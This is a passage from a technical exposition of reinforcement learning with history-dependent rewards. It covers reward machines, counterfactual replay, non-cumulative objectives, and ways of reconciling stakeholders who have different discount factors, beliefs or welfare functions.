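Entering the office earns a reward of 0 at step 1 and 1 at step 5. The agent can tell these cases apart because it chooses its actions based on the pair (s, u), where u is the machine's state. In a grid with 100 cells, the two unfinished machine states give 200 augmented states.

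In the general form of the machine, each state selects a reward function instead of a number. The reward can then include a small penalty for the force a robot applies while it works through the stages of a task. A machine with a single state gives an ordinary Markovian reward. With more states, a machine can express sequences, loops, conditions and subtasks that the agent may finish in any order. Designers who prefer temporal logic can write a formula and have software translate it into a machine.

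### Replaying each experience from every memory state

An agent that treats each pair (s, u) as a separate state has a lot to relearn. For example, after learning the route to the office without coffee, it may have to learn the same route again with coffee.

Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this with a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. It works with learning algorithms that can learn from actions they would not have chosen themselves, such as Q-learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in the augmented state (s, u) and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards

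r + γ max over a′ of q(s′, u′, a′)

CRM makes this update once for every machine state, not only the one the machine was in. For each machine state ū, it computes the reward and next machine state that the same transition would have produced if the machine had been in ū.

At step 1 in the table, the agent entered the office without coffee and earned nothing. CRM records this, and also records that the same move in the state "has coffee" would have earned 1. If the estimate for the move with coffee was 0 and each update goes halfway to its target, the estimate rises to 0.5 before the agent has ever picked up coffee.

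These extra experiences are valid training data even though the agent never had them. The machine's state doesn't affect how the agent moves through the building, so the transition has the same probability whatever that state is, and the machine's rules give the exact reward. CRM with table-based Q-learning therefore still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The same method works for memories that are not automata. For example, FairQCM applies it to memories of how fairly an agent has treated people so far.

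The gains from CRM can be large. In one experiment, a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points, with a reward for each completed lap. With CRM, it averaged 9 laps by the end of training. Without CRM, the same learning algorithm was still no better than random after 30 million training steps, which took more than three days of computation.

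Toro Icarte and colleagues then designed a task to show where CRM struggles. The robot had to run past a chain of markers and was rewarded only at the last one. Replaying an early stretch of the run from a later machine state doesn't help, because the robot is still far from the final marker. CRM reached that marker in only some runs. A method that trained a separate policy for each stage did best, but each policy ignores what comes after its own stage. In the lap task, the robot trained this way ran into every turn at full speed, overshot, and completed about 6 laps.

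CRM also needs more computation for each step, because it makes one update per machine state. Training took 11.9 seconds instead of 2.5 on a single office task, and 49 minutes instead of 1.3 on ten tasks in a Minecraft-like grid. The extra computation is worthwhile when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a physical robot, but not when a fast simulator can supply plenty of it.

### Objectives that are not sums

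Some objectives depend on history only through the rewards. A network operator may care about the slowest link on a route, and an investor about steady gains. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for maximising the expected value of any function f of an episode's rewards. As in Bowling and colleagues' construction for utilities over histories, the new reward at each step is the change in f. Nägele and colleagues add a compact memory so the agent can calculate this change without storing every reward.

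For the minimum, the memory is the lowest reward so far. The agent receives its first reward in full. After that it receives nothing unless it sets a new low, in which case it loses the difference. For the mean, the memory holds two numbers, the running total and the count. The table applies both to an episode with rewards of 5, 3, 4 and 1:

| Original reward | Lowest so far | New reward (minimum) | Mean so far | New reward (mean) |
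|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 3.25 | −0.75 |
| **Sum: 13** | | **1** | | **3.25** |

The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of investment performance, is the mean gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. It can be tracked with the running mean, the running mean of the squared gains, and the count. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, which for these four rewards is 12.75 − 10.56 = 2.19. The standard deviation is then 1.48 and the ratio 2.2. After a single reward the standard deviation is 0 and the ratio is undefined, so a designer also needs a convention for the first step, such as a reward of zero.

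The memory is necessary even in tiny problems. Nägele and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a risky one that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. The goal is to maximise the expected minimum of the two rewards. After a 1, the risky action is better, with an expected minimum of 0.7 compared with 0 for the safe action. After a −1, the minimum can't rise above −1, so the agent should play safe. This policy averages −0.15. An earlier method that ignores the first reward always plays safe and averages −0.5. Always taking the risk would average −0.2, so the earlier method doesn't find even the best policy that ignores the first reward.

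A fixed number of running quantities is enough whenever f can be calculated from sums, products, maxima or minima that the agent updates one reward at a time. The median generally can't be calculated this way, because later rewards can make almost any earlier one the middle value. The same approach can handle stakeholders with different discount factors if the memory tracks how much weight each stakeholder's future rewards still carry. It can also handle a nonlinear utility if the memory tracks each stakeholder's accumulated reward and the agent can still observe rewards after deployment.

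In experiments, the exact objective often beat the usual approximation. A simulated spacecraft penalized for its top speed found better trade-offs between speed and a good landing than one penalized for its squared speed at every step. In another test, agents simplified diagrams of quantum processes, and only the best diagram found during an episode counted. An agent trained on that objective needed about half as many steps to reach the best performance as one trained on the sum of improvements. Nägele and colleagues suggest that the sum discourages exploration because it penalizes an agent for making a diagram temporarily worse on the way to a better one.

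The results were less encouraging in the investment experiment, where agents traded 11 stock indices. Agents trained on the exact Sharpe ratio achieved a ratio of 13.3 on the training years, compared with 10.5 for those trained on an older approximation. On later, unseen years, the ratios were 0.51 and 0.53, respectively. The agents had overfitted the training years, and the more accurate objective did not prevent this.

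### Tasks that need unlimited counting

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can count only up to a fixed limit. Suppose a robot should deliver exactly as many cups as people have ordered, with no limit on orders. The machine must be in a different state after five orders than after six, because the right number of deliveries differs. The same is true for any two different numbers of orders, so no finite machine is large enough.

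*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the machine. Each order raises a counter, each delivery lowers it, and the machine can check whether the counter is at zero. These machines can express any pattern of events that a computer program could recognise. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds a stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first one out. This suits nested tasks, such as opening a series of doors and then closing them in reverse order.

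These extensions make a task easier to write down, but not necessarily easier to learn. If the right action depends on the counter, the augmented state has to include the counter's value. In an episode of at most 100 steps with at most one order per step, an ordinary machine with 101 states could do the same counting. An agent that learns from a table would have to visit all of those states either way, unless it can replay experience across them or generalise from one count to the next.

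### Memories that multiply the state space

Adding even a small memory to the state can make learning slow. Tracking ten independent yes-or-no facts multiplies the number of states by 1,024, and an algorithm that treats every augmented state as new must explore each one separately.

Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, reduce this cost by splitting the augmented transition into two parts. Writing q for the automaton's state,

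P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(q′ | s′, q)

The first factor describes the environment and the second describes the memory. The QR-Max algorithm learns the two separately, so what it learns about the environment applies in every memory state.

QR-Max builds on R-Max, an older algorithm that counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a threshold, R-Max treats the action as leading to the highest possible reward, which encourages the agent to try it. With 100 environment states, 4 actions, 10 memory states and a threshold of 39 (the value Trapasso and colleagues used), R-Max on the augmented states needs 100 × 10 × 4 × 39 = 156,000 samples to fill in its model. QR-Max needs 100 × 4 × 39 = 15,600 samples for the environment and at most 1,000 more for the automaton, which is deterministic and so needs only one observation of each transition.

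Trapasso and colleagues prove that QR-Max is "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high probability, the number of steps on which its policy falls noticeably short of optimal is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem. The bound contains the smaller, separated count. They also tested QR-Max on grid tasks, along with a version called QR-MaxRM that is given the automaton's rules in advance. The table shows the average number of steps each algorithm took to match an optimal policy. QRM is an earlier algorithm that is equivalent to CRM when the agent stores its value estimates in a table.

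| Task | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM | R-Max | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a letter and a coffee (10 × 10 grid) | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| Office with walls and fragile ornaments (12 × 9) | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| Maze with a good and a poor coffee machine (15 × 15) | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

Comparing QR-Max with R-Max is the fairest test of the separation, since both explore in the same optimistic way. QR-Max needed 3 to 11 times fewer steps. The much larger gap between QR-Max and QRM in the maze comes mostly from differences in exploration. The nearer coffee machine gives a reward of 1 and the farther one gives 1,000, and QRM kept using the nearer one for millions of steps. All the algorithms had access to the automaton's current state, which is a strong assumption outside a simulator.

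The memory grows even faster when there are several objectives. If five stakeholders each have a reward machine with 4 states, the combined machine has up to 4⁵ = 1,024 states. In *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026) build such combined machines, which output a vector with one reward per objective. They limit the size by starting from the initial state and adding only combinations that some sequence of events can produce. If two machines respond to the same event, many combinations never occur.

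The approach was tested in a 25-cell grid with two buttons, A and B. One objective rewards the sequence A, B, B and the other rewards B, A, A. The sequences can overlap, so an agent can complete both with five presses (A, B, B, A, A) instead of six. The aim was to find the whole Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no policy can do better on one objective without doing worse on the other.

In one task, the agent could complete the first sequence only once but repeat the second indefinitely. A standard multi-objective algorithm found only a couple of points on the front, while the same algorithm with CRM found all of them but took considerably more computing time. When both sequences could repeat, the version with CRM again found the complete front. However, episodes ended after 200 steps, which cut off many of its planned policies, and the standard algorithm scored better on two of the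 three quality measures.

The combined machine makes the rewards Markovian, but when there are several objectives, its state may not hold enough information for the agent to choose its actions. For example, a policy that completes B, A, A exactly three times and then completes the other sequence, which ends the episode, achieves one of the best available trade-offs. The machine for B, A, A returns to its starting state after each completion, so its state doesn't show how many times the agent has completed the sequence. The agent has to keep count itself to achieve this trade-off.

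### Event detectors that make mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the labelling function is correct. A labelling error can affect later steps because it changes the machine's state. Suppose a camera wrongly reports "coffee" in 1% of steps. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one false report is about 40%. One false report moves the machine to "has coffee", and the agent sets off for the office with nothing to deliver. The agent can no longer observe the machine's true state, so the problem becomes partially observable.

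Toro Icarte and colleagues listed noisy detectors as an open problem in 2020. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a method for agents that have unreliable sensors and don't know the reward machine in advance. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. Prob-IRM looks for the machine that explains the most low-uncertainty histories, and alternates between improving the machine and improving the policy. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac (2026) found that its agents performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines in both discrete and continuous environments, and better than agents that summarised their history with a recurrent neural network.

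The rewards can be noisy too. A method that treats rewards of 0.98 and 1.02 as different will add extra machine states to explain the difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes earlier methods for learning reward machines as fragile for this reason, and uses machines whose outputs are random.

### When nobody knows what to remember

In many problems the designer can recognise a good outcome but can't say which events matter. The agent then has to learn what to remember as well as a policy. In principle, two histories can share a memory state if every possible continuation would earn the same rewards after either of them. A learner can therefore treat histories as equivalent until it sees a continuation that earns different rewards after each. This closely resembles inferring a grammar from example sentences, and *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition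 Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits Gaon and Brafman with bringing techniques from grammar inference into reinforcement learning.

Such methods usually start from a known list of events. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) does not need this list. It jointly trains one component to turn raw observations into symbols and another to act as the automaton, so that together they predict the rewards the agent has received. The policy then uses the learned automaton's state as its memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues had also listed this joint learning as unsolved.

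Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, go further and infer the machine from an expert's behaviour, without seeing any rewards. If the expert turns left in a corridor on one occasion and right on another, the two occasions may belong to different stages of the task. The paper shows which trajectories contain enough information to recover the machine, and how a learner can request extensions of particular trajectories to get the missing information. Its demonstrations are in small grid worlds.

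Kar and colleagues give the agent a fixed set of memory states with no assigned meaning, rather than looking for an automaton that explains the rewards. One neural network chooses the next memory state based on the old one, the last action and the new observation. A second network chooses an action based on the memory state. Both choices are random, and training makes a memory update more likely if the episode goes well after it, just as it does for an action. The agent thus learns to remember whatever helps it earn reward.

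This algorithm, called ASMPG, did better on all five test tasks than two methods that train the memory to predict future observations. The tasks included navigating mazes, deciding when to repair a machine, and choosing treatments for patients whose resistance to a drug builds up unseen. In most of them the difficulty is a hidden state, not a reward that depends on the past, so the results are only indirect evidence about tasks like the coffee robot's.

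The guarantee is also weaker than the one for QR-Max. After K updates, the average squared slope of the expected return shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. The algorithm therefore approaches a point where small changes no longer help, but a very different memory might still be much better. Its estimates of the slope also vary a lot between episodes. The usual remedy is to train a critic, a second model that predicts the return. Nobody yet knows how to do this efficiently here, because the return depends on the whole history and the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

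## Stakeholders who discount the future differently

Skalse and Abate showed that when several stakeholders each have their own reward, a single per-transition reward can generally reproduce only a fixed weighted sum of their returns. Even this fails when some stakeholders discount the future more than others. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that a consistent compromise between different discount factors needs a reward that depends on the past. Storing one extra number per stakeholder is enough to compute that reward.

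### An agent that never starts work

Every day, the agent in Pitis's example either works or plays. A day of play pays 0.5 to one objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work pays 0.3 to another, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The objectives could belong to two people, or to one person who wants both. The agent values a plan by adding the two returns:

| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Sum |
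|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Working forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00. Delaying work by a day reduces that value by a tenth, or 0.30, and adds 0.50 from play. Delaying it by a second day loses another 0.27 but adds only 0.25, because the play objective discounts the future more steeply. The best plan is therefore to play today and work from tomorrow on.

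An agent that replans each day faces the same table, so its best plan is always to play today and start work tomorrow. As a result, it plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

A memoryless policy can't reach 3.20 either. The environment has only one state, so such a policy must play with the same probability p every day, which is worth 3 − 2p. Its best option is to always work (p = 0), which is worth 3.00. Only an agent that remembers whether it has already played can get the other 0.20.

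Similar reversals occur when the stakeholders receive identical rewards but discount the future differently. Suppose the agent averages their discounting, so that a reward of 1 counts as 1 today, 0.70 tomorrow, 0.53 in two days and 0.43 in three. The agent would choose 1 today over 1.35 tomorrow, but it would also choose 1.35 in three days over 1 in two days. Two days later, it would switch to the reward of 1, which is now available immediately.

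Economists call this pattern present bias. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) credits Jackson and Yariv with proving that every weighted average of different exponential discount functions has it. Such an average is not exponential, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains that any non-exponential discount function can lead to preferences that change as time passes.

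### What a consistent compromise has to satisfy

Pitis starts from conditions that a reasonable compromise should meet. The agent, like each objective it serves, should satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which make it a maximiser of expected utility. Two more conditions concern time and the stakeholders:

- Dynamic consistency: if the agent prefers "do a, then follow plan A" to "do a, then follow plan B", it still prefers plan A to plan B once it has done a. The agent that keeps re-planning violates this, because on Monday it wants to work on Tuesday, and on Tuesday it doesn't.
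- Pareto indifference: if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the agent. This prevents the agent from having wishes of its own.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference together make the agent's utility a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities, plus a constant:

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

Each lottery gives the stakeholders a list of expected utilities. By Pareto indifference, the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same list, so its utility depends only on the list. A coin toss between two lotteries has a list halfway between theirs. Since the agent maximises expected utility, its utility for the coin toss is also halfway between its utilities for the two lotteries. The same holds for every other mixture, and a function that preserves all mixtures is a weighted sum of the list's entries plus a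 constant.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Pareto indifference even allows negative weights, but a stronger condition rules them out by requiring that the agent must prefer A to B if somebody prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A.

### Why the discount factors have to match

Suppose the agent's preferences are also Markovian, so that the past doesn't affect how it ranks futures from the current state. Pitis proves that all these conditions can hold together only if every objective with a non-zero weight has the same discount factor. The proof needs enough variety among the possible futures for the objectives' values to vary independently. It then goes roughly like this:

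1. Take an action followed by one of two futures, A and B. Let Δᵢ be how much more objective i values A than B at the moment the future begins.
2. Before the action, objective i discounts this difference to γᵢΔᵢ. By Harsanyi's theorem, the difference is worth Σ wᵢγᵢΔᵢ to the agent.
3. After the action, Harsanyi's theorem applies again, and the difference is worth Σ wᵢΔᵢ. The weights are the same as before because the agent ignores the past.
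4. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank A and B in the same order at both moments. This has to be true of lotteries over futures as well, so the two sums must be proportional. Call the factor between them γ_Σ, the agent's own discount factor. Then Σ wᵢγᵢΔᵢ = γ_Σ Σ wᵢΔᵢ.
5. Now pick two futures that differ only for objective i. All the other Δs are 0, which leaves wᵢγᵢ = γ_Σwᵢ. Unless wᵢ is 0, γᵢ equals γ_Σ. The same argument works for every objective, so all their discount factors are equal.

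For example, suppose future A is worth 1.1 to the play objective and nothing to the work objective, while future B is worth 1 to work and nothing to play. If both futures start tomorrow, A is worth 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 today and B is worth 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so an agent that weights the objectives equally prefers B. Tomorrow the same agent compares 1.1 with 1 and prefers A.

Giving each state its own weights doesn't solve the problem in general. The weights in the next state would have to be proportional to wᵢγᵢ, and when the agent came back to the first state, they would have to return to their old values. This is impossible if the stakeholders discounted the round trip by different amounts.

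If all stakeholders have the same discount factor, the problem disappears, because the agent can treat the weighted sum of their rewards as one ordinary reward. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often choose discount factors to make training work, not to describe anyone's preferences, and in that case they may as well choose a single one. But if the discount factors describe real preferences, replacing them with a shared one changes the outcome. With any shared discount factor and equal weights, the agent in Pitis's example should play every day, since a day of play gives more reward than a day of work, and the patient stakeholder would get nothing.

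Economists had already found similar conflicts. Zuber (2011) showed in *The aggregation of preferences* that a group's preferences can respect unanimous wishes, ignore the past and stay consistent over time only under strict conditions that individual preferences are unlikely to meet. Jackson and Yariv (2015) concluded in *Collective dynamic choice* that if people differ at all in patience, every efficient method of combining their preferences is inconsistent over time unless it follows one person's preferences.

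Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, replied that this conclusion comes from running together three different properties:

- Time consistency: a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- Time invariance: the group ranks futures in the same way at every date, whatever happened before.
- Stationarity: from any one date, delaying two options equally never changes their ranking.

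Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group whose members differ in patience cannot have stationary preferences unless one member dictates them, so it must also give up time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv took time invariance for granted, but a group that gives it up can still be time-consistent.

### Weights that remember

Pitis's solution gives up the same property. The agent's weights may depend on the history, and after it takes action a in state s and lands in s′, they change as follows:

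wᵢ(hsas′) = wᵢ(hs) γᵢ(s,a)

Here hs is the history h ending in the current state s. At each step, the agent's reward is the sum of the objectives' rewards, each multiplied by its current weight. In this version, the agent's discount factor is 1 because the weights already include the discounting.

In the example, both weights start at 1, so play is worth 0.5 on the first day and work is worth 0.3. The agent plays. The weights then become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever from the second day is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while one more day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. Its total is 0.50 + 2.70 = 3.20, the value it calculated on the first day.

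To make this reward Markovian again, the designer adds the current weights to the state, one number per objective.

Only the ratios between the weights affect the agent's decisions, so the agent can use any positive discount factor γ_Σ if it also divides every new weight by γ_Σ. With γ_Σ = 0.9, the second day's weights are 0.56 and 1 instead of 0.5 and 0.9, but the agent multiplies that day's rewards by 0.9, so every plan keeps its value. The stakeholders' preferences therefore don't determine the agent's discount factor, and a designer can pick a convenient one. Using the largest of the objectives' discount factors keeps the weight of the objective with that factor constant, which leaves one fewer weight to update and stops all the weights from shrinking towards zero.

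If the discount factors are constant, the weight of objective i after t steps is its starting weight times γᵢᵗ, so the agent can calculate it from the elapsed time without remembering anything it did. Millner and Heal had derived the same weights, up to scaling, for groups that share a stream of consumption. Pitis's version also covers discount factors that depend on the state and action, for which the elapsed time isn't enough. Suppose a delivery robot serves a shop and a customer, and the customer's interest ends when the parcel arrives. The customer's discount factor for the delivery is 0, so the customer's weight is 0 from then on, and the robot's actions determine when that happens.

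Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, worked out how to find the best policy when the discount factors are constant. In their example, two people own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate it at a one-time cost of $1 million each, after which it earns each of them $6 million a year. The patient owner has a discount factor of 2/3 and the impatient one 1/3. Their formula gives these returns, in millions of dollars:

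| Years before renovating | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The patient owner would renovate at once and the impatient one would never renovate, but their combined total is highest if they wait exactly two years. A memoryless agent can't follow that plan because it can't track how many years have passed. Renovating with probability 1/4 each year gives it a total of 13.67, which beats renovating at once or never but is less than the 14.11 from waiting two years.

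Bahmani and colleagues prove that the agent should eventually do whatever is best for the most patient stakeholder and use the others' preferences only to break ties, because an impatient stakeholder's gains shrink faster than a patient one's losses. Their algorithm first finds this long-run policy. It then works backwards from the point where departing from that policy no longer helps, choosing the best action for each state and step. The resulting policy needs no randomness and no memory except a step counter.

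The algorithm is efficient unless two discount factors are extremely close. In one family of examples, it has to plan 762 steps ahead for discount factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, and 120,324 steps ahead for 0.50251 and 0.50249. Deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, so a designer who leaves out the counter has a harder problem to solve and often ends up with a worse policy.

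*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) provides some evidence that consistency matters in training. It tests agents with non-exponential discounting on 50 Atari games. One agent adjusted its discounting to the time that had passed since the start. Another also knew the time but discounted at every step as if it were the first. The first agent, whose discounting was consistent, generally learned faster and reached higher returns. The experiment supports Pitis's scheme only indirectly because the agents had no stakeholders to reconcile, and the averages come from three runs per game.

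The impossibility can also be avoided without memory. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) cites work by Feng and Ke and by Hayashi and Lombardi that weakens the Pareto condition. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) drops expected discounted utility for choices in which a reward arrives at an uncertain time. Each person converts the uncertain time into a definite date that they consider equally good, and the group averages these dates. This method respects unanimous preferences and different degrees of patience without violating stationarity. However, it covers only this kind of choice, and a reinforcement learning agent would lose the additive rewards that make the Bellman equation work.

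### When the first day rules forever

An agent with Pitis's weights always follows the plan that was best on the first day, so the first day's preferences override those of every later day. In the example, play's weight relative to work's falls to 5/9 of its previous value each day. By the eleventh day, play's weight is 0.3% of work's. The agent would then choose a day of work worth 0.3 over a day of play worth 100, even though the impatient stakeholder would still want the play as much as ever.

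Whether this is fair depends on who the stakeholders are. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60, which a planner divides equally. Ada is impatient and spends her share quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner, looking only at the future, would treat the sisters' claims as equal and give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already had her share. A time-consistent planner respects that objection, because shifting the weights as Pitis describes is equivalent to keeping fixed weights on each sister's lifetime utility, including what she has already enjoyed.

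Their other example is a country that finds enough oil to last for generations. The citizens in each period decide how much to extract, and they disagree about how much the future matters. Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible here, since each generation will decide for itself and nobody from the first will be around to enforce the original plan. They predict that such groups will behave this way but don't claim that it is right. Still, it is hard to see why the people who were alive when a system was switched on should bind everyone who comes later.

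There is some evidence on how real groups behave. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study of household spending in which Adams and colleagues strongly rejected the idea that households act on a single, fixed discount factor, but found considerable support for a model in which the members' weights shift over time as consistency requires. In a laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose payments on behalf of groups whose members differed in patience. Nearly everyone violated stationarity. But each choice was final, so the experiment can't show whether people would have abandoned a plan halfway through.

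Pitis considers two compromises between following the first day's plan and ignoring it. In the simplest form of one, N-step commitment, the agent follows its plan for N steps, then resets the weights and plans again. If it resets every seven days, it plays one day a week and works the other six. Measured with the first day's weights, this schedule is worth 2.93, less than always working. Resetting every 30 days is worth 3.19, close to the maximum of 3.20, and still gives the impatient stakeholder a day of play every month.

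The other is historical discounting, in which the influence of past preferences fades gradually at a rate set by a parameter η between 0 and 1. A simple rule of this kind blends the weights carried over from the past with the starting weights:

new wᵢ = η × γᵢ × old wᵢ + (1 − η) × starting wᵢ

With η = 1, this is the fully consistent agent, and with η = 0, it is the agent that starts afresh every day. The agent plays whenever play's weight is more than 0.6 times work's, because a day of work pays 0.6 times as much as a day of play. Applied to the example, the rule gives:

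| η | Play's weight relative to work's on day 2 | In the long run | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Plays every day |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.73 | Plays every day |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.57 | Plays for two days, then works |
| 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.28 | Plays for one day, then works |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0 | Plays for one day, then works |

Some forgetting does little harm here. With η = 0.7, the agent breaks its plan once, by playing on the second day, and the result is worth 3.18 instead of 3.20. Play's weight also stays well above zero, so the agent could still choose play later if a day of it were unusually good. But if η is below 2/3, the agent never settles on working. The right value of η varies by problem, because it depends on how much authority past preferences should have over present ones.

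The same difficulty arises within one person. *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone whose short-term and long-term rewards have different discount rates. According to the post, none of the obvious remedies is ideal, including the most obvious one, which is to freeze today's reward and use it from then on.

### Different beliefs and different scales

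Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the same events. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show what goes wrong when they don't. In their example, a robot must divide a cake between two people, each of whom values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. One is 90% sure the cake will be red and the other is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it promises the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to splitting it. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake can't give them both that expectation.

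Critch and Russell prove that to avoid missing such gains, the agent must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what the agent has since observed. If the cake is red, the weights go from 1:1 to 9:1, and the first person gets the whole cake. Pitis's rule is much the same, but it multiplies by a discount factor instead of a probability. The agent therefore needs memory when stakeholders disagree about the facts, even if they are equally patient.

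It is less clear that an agent should honour such bets. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while an even split produces 40. Both people like the bet only because each thinks the other is mistaken, and at least one of them must be badly wrong about the odds. A designer who prioritises the stakeholders' actual welfare could reasonably refuse to apply the Pareto condition here. The choice of weights is also not the only source of the conflict. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) recounts Philippe Mongin's proof from the 1990s that when people differ in both tastes and beliefs, a group generally can't satisfy the Pareto condition and also maximise expected utility under beliefs of its own.

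The weights raise another problem, since adding utilities makes sense only if one person's units are comparable with another's. In Pitis's example, doubling the reward for play would not change how plans rank under the play objective, because multiplying a utility by a positive number preserves its ranking. But it would change the best overall plan from one day of play to three. Peitler and Schlag propose rescaling each person's utility so that the worst option counts as 0 and the best as 1. They derive this from axioms, including one that treats all individuals alike. The options can be those currently available or all those that could ever arise in the setting, depending on which of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for social choice the designer relaxes.

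In the work-and-play example, the best possible return is 1.00 for the play objective and 3.00 for the work objective. Rescaling both to 1 leaves a day of play at 0.5 and reduces a day of work from 0.3 to 0.1. The best plan is then to play for three days before starting work. This plan is worth 1.60, compared with 1.40 for playing only one day first. The agent should rescale only at the start and carry the weights forward. If it rescaled and weighed the objectives equally every morning, it would face the same choice each day as on the first, and it would go back to playing forever.

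## Utilities that are nonlinear in each stakeholder's total

Pitis's agent changes its weights over time, but at every step it adds up the stakeholders' weighted rewards. Many ideas of fairness can't be expressed as a sum like this. A designer may care most about whoever has received the least, or may think an extra unit of reward does more good for someone who has little. To follow such a rule, an agent has to track each stakeholder's total reward separately and compare the totals.

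The usual tool is a vector reward, which has one component per stakeholder. A step that pays Ann 2 and Bob nothing has the reward (2, 0). Adding these vectors along a trajectory gives each stakeholder's total, and a welfare function W turns the totals into a single number. Three welfare functions are common:

- The sum treats a unit as equally valuable whoever receives it.
- The minimum counts only the total of the worst-off stakeholder.
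- The Nash product multiplies the totals. It is zero if anyone gets nothing, and for a given sum it is highest when everyone gets the same. Many papers use the geometric mean instead, which is the nth root of the product for n stakeholders.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) places the average, the geometric mean and the minimum in one family, the generalised means, where a parameter p sets how much extra weight goes to stakeholders with lower totals. At p = 1 the generalised mean is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. For totals of 9 and 1, the average is 5, the geometric mean is 3 and the minimum is 1.

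Keeping the components separate also helps when the desired trade-off changes. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt to such a change almost immediately. An agent that sees only a combined reward can't easily do this.

### Why past payments matter

Peng and colleagues describe a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left. A ride within A or within B takes one step, as does driving empty from A to B. The taxi can finish with ride totals for A and B of (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). Only (1, 1) has a Nash product above zero, but no weighted sum ranks it first, as in the earlier example of the worst-off rule.

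To reach (1, 1), the taxi gives one ride in A and then leaves for B. It takes both actions from A, so its choice of action must depend on which passengers it has already served as well as on its location.

A planner that considers only future rewards will make mistakes when the welfare function W is nonlinear. Suppose W is the Nash product and an agent can choose between future totals of (1, 1) and (10, 0). The products of these totals are 1 and 0, so (1, 1) looks better. But if the stakeholders have already received (0, 10), the final totals will be (1, 11) or (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100. Past rewards wouldn't affect the choice if W were a sum, because they would add the same amount to both options, but they generally do matter when W is nonlinear.

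### Averaging before or after

Chance adds a further choice, because a designer can apply the welfare function before or after averaging over trajectories. Writing R for the vector of totals, the two criteria are:

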